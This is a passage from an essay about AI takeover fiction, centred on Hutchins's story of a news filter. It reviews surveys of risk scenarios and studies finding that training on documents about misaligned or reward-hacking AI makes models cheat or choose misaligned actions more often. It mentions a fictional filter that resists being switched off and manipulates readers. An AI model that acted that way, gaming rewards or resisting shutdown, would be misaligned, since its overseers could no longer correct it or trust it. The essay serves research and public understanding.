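A related mistake is to treat a refuted detail as a refutation of the whole argument. For example, Meta's decision to stop paying fact-checkers affects only the opening of Hutchins's story, not the argument about ranking systems, so a critic would be wrong to say that it disproved Hutchins's premise.

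Stories invite this confusion because they don't show which details matter and which are decoration. The AI Futures Project lists this among the drawbacks of its own method, and notes that it would be awkward to write that something happens "with 38% probability" in the middle of a narrative. It tries to help readers with footnotes and supplements. Hutchins's commenters helped informally by pointing out that the story didn't need Murpt or the defeat of Fox News.

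If defenders dismiss every failed detail as inessential, however, no event could count against their argument. They can avoid this by stating beforehand which details the argument depends on. For the news filter, these would include an objective that rewards long-term changes in readers, an audience with few independent sources, and control over other people's software. If companies reliably trained ranking systems that ignored their effects on readers, defenders should acknowledge that Hutchins's story is seriously weakened.

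### What readers and researchers make of such stories

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (*PNAS*, 2025), tests the common complaint that takeover stories distract the public from harms AI is already causing. In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe, whatever they had read.

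This is good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, but headlines are much shorter than stories, and the study measured people's stated concerns, not their votes or donations. Legislators have limited time, so existential risk could still displace other subjects in parliament even if ordinary readers can worry about both.

Stories may also be less persuasive than their writers hope. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems that concentrated on facts and evidence changed more minds than those that told stories. But a short conversation with a chatbot is very different from fiction, and the experiments didn't test whether a story makes people willing to consider a subject they had previously found ridiculous, which was closer to Hutchins's aim.

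Researchers don't agree on which story is the most likely. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), 75 researchers in AI safety and governance assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely it was that each of several scenarios was responsible. The scenarios included a takeover by a single superintelligence, both parts of *What failure looks like*, war and deliberate misuse. No scenario was the clear favourite. The researchers disagreed with one another, had little confidence in their own estimates, and gave substantial probability to scenarios that weren't on the list.

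The survey's results could support the view that there are many routes to catastrophe, but we would also expect them if nobody knew much about the subject. The survey also included only people who already worked on AI risk.

A much broader survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), found more agreement about the kind of danger in the first half of Hutchins's story. Of the 2,778 AI researchers Katja Grace and colleagues questioned, 86% considered the spread of false information by AI a substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 79% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. They were not judging a scenario where the AI itself decides to manipulate people, so their answers are better evidence for the story's setting than for its plot.

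Fiction may have a more modest use in explaining concepts that many AI experts don't know. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts also tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. This doesn't prove that learning about the ideas would worry them, since people who are already worried read more about the subject. But a story in which a filter tries to stay switched on so that it can keep removing hoaxes explains instrumental convergence in a few lines, and even experts who reject the idea would then understand it.

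### Could the stories teach AI to behave badly?

Language models learn from text that includes fiction and forum posts about AI that deceives people and seizes power. Developers then train the model to act as an AI assistant. If most of the AI characters in that text scheme, the model might learn to predict that an AI schemes, and so scheme when it acts as one. In that case, stories written to help prevent a takeover would make one slightly more likely.

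Training a model on documents about AI can change how it behaves, as happened when Højmark and colleagues trained o3 on invented ones. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic used documents that discussed AI systems cheating to get a higher score but contained no examples of how to do it. Models trained on documents that presented such cheating as typical became more inclined to cheat. Standard further training removed the most serious cheating, but some milder effects remained.

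Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of each model's training text was about AI behaviour. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Training the models afterwards to act as assistants weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them.

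The models were small compared with the leading ones in 2026, and the researchers measured the models' choices in written test scenarios. They also added a great many documents to the training data, while Hutchins's post is a single document of about 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words). That would be one part in ten billion of a 15-trillion-token training set. Any real effect would have to come from the whole genre, including a century of science fiction.

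It is doubtful that people should stop writing about AI takeover. Silence would achieve nothing if the stories have no effect on models, and if they do have an effect, somebody needs to tell developers about the danger. Silence would have been the best policy only if this were the one dangerous kind of text and nobody had written any of it yet, but such stories have existed since at least 1968, when *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out.

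Developers are better placed to deal with the problem, because they choose the training data. They could leave out stories about AI takeover, though a model that knew nothing about the subject might be less useful to people trying to prevent one. The results of Tice and colleagues suggest adding examples of AI behaving well instead. A company could have a language model write a million stories in which the filter notices that it could swing an election, tells its engineers and goes back to checking facts. Few people would want to read them, but that wouldn't matter because they would be used only for training.
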